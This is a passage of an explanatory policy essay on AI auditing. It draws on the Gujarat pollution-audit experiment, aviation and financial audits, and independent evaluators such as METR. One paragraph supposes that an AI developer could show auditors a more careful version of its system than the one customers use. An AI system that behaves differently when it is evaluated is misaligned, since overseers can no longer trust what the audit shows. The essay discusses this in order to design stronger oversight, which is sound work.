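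### From factories and accounts to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. Their method depended on a measurement that a second team could repeat. Some AI audits meet this condition. A second auditor can submit the same 2,500 loan applications and compare the approval rates, if the lender keeps a copy of the system version that the first auditor tested. The regulator could then recheck one audit in five and pay accurate auditors more. The regulator could not recheck a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low in the same way, because no second measurement would show who was right.

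Surprise rechecks also have a rough equivalent in AI. In Gujarat, plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have switched on their filters for the day. An AI company could similarly give auditors a more careful version of its system. A rechecker posing as an ordinary customer might notice the difference, at least for products open to the public.

Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat, probably because the plants expected the regulator to act on them. Between 2008 and 2011, the regulator's inspections of plants in the study led to 4,269 actions, from warning letters to orders cutting off electricity. New York's hiring law does not penalize employers for a bad result. Random assignment and rechecks would make the published ratios more accurate, but employers might still have little reason to improve them.

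Financial auditors have an advantage over AI auditors because accountants largely agree on how to count money. Aviation has long required independent auditors to check how an aircraft's parts work together, following established standards. Davis and colleagues contrast this with AI, where one survey found that over 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI examined the model and only 3 per cent examined the complete system. An audit of the lender's model alone could miss loan officers who approve whatever the model recommends. Even mature systems can fail badly. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing changed the control software without adequate review.

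Random assignment also needs enough auditors and clients. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and New York's hiring-audit market could perhaps support something similar. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and few outsiders are qualified to evaluate them. Kahn notes that AI companies often hire such people away with lucrative offers. Choosing at random among two or three evaluators would achieve little, and a company might reasonably object to opening its confidential records to an evaluator it had no reason to trust.

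The other parts of the Gujarat reform would be easier to copy. A regulator could charge developers a levy, use it to pay evaluators, and decide what the evaluators examine and when their work is finished. METR already refuses cash from AI companies, so the main benefit to METR would be that Anthropic could no longer stop an evaluation midway or end METR's access after a harsh report.
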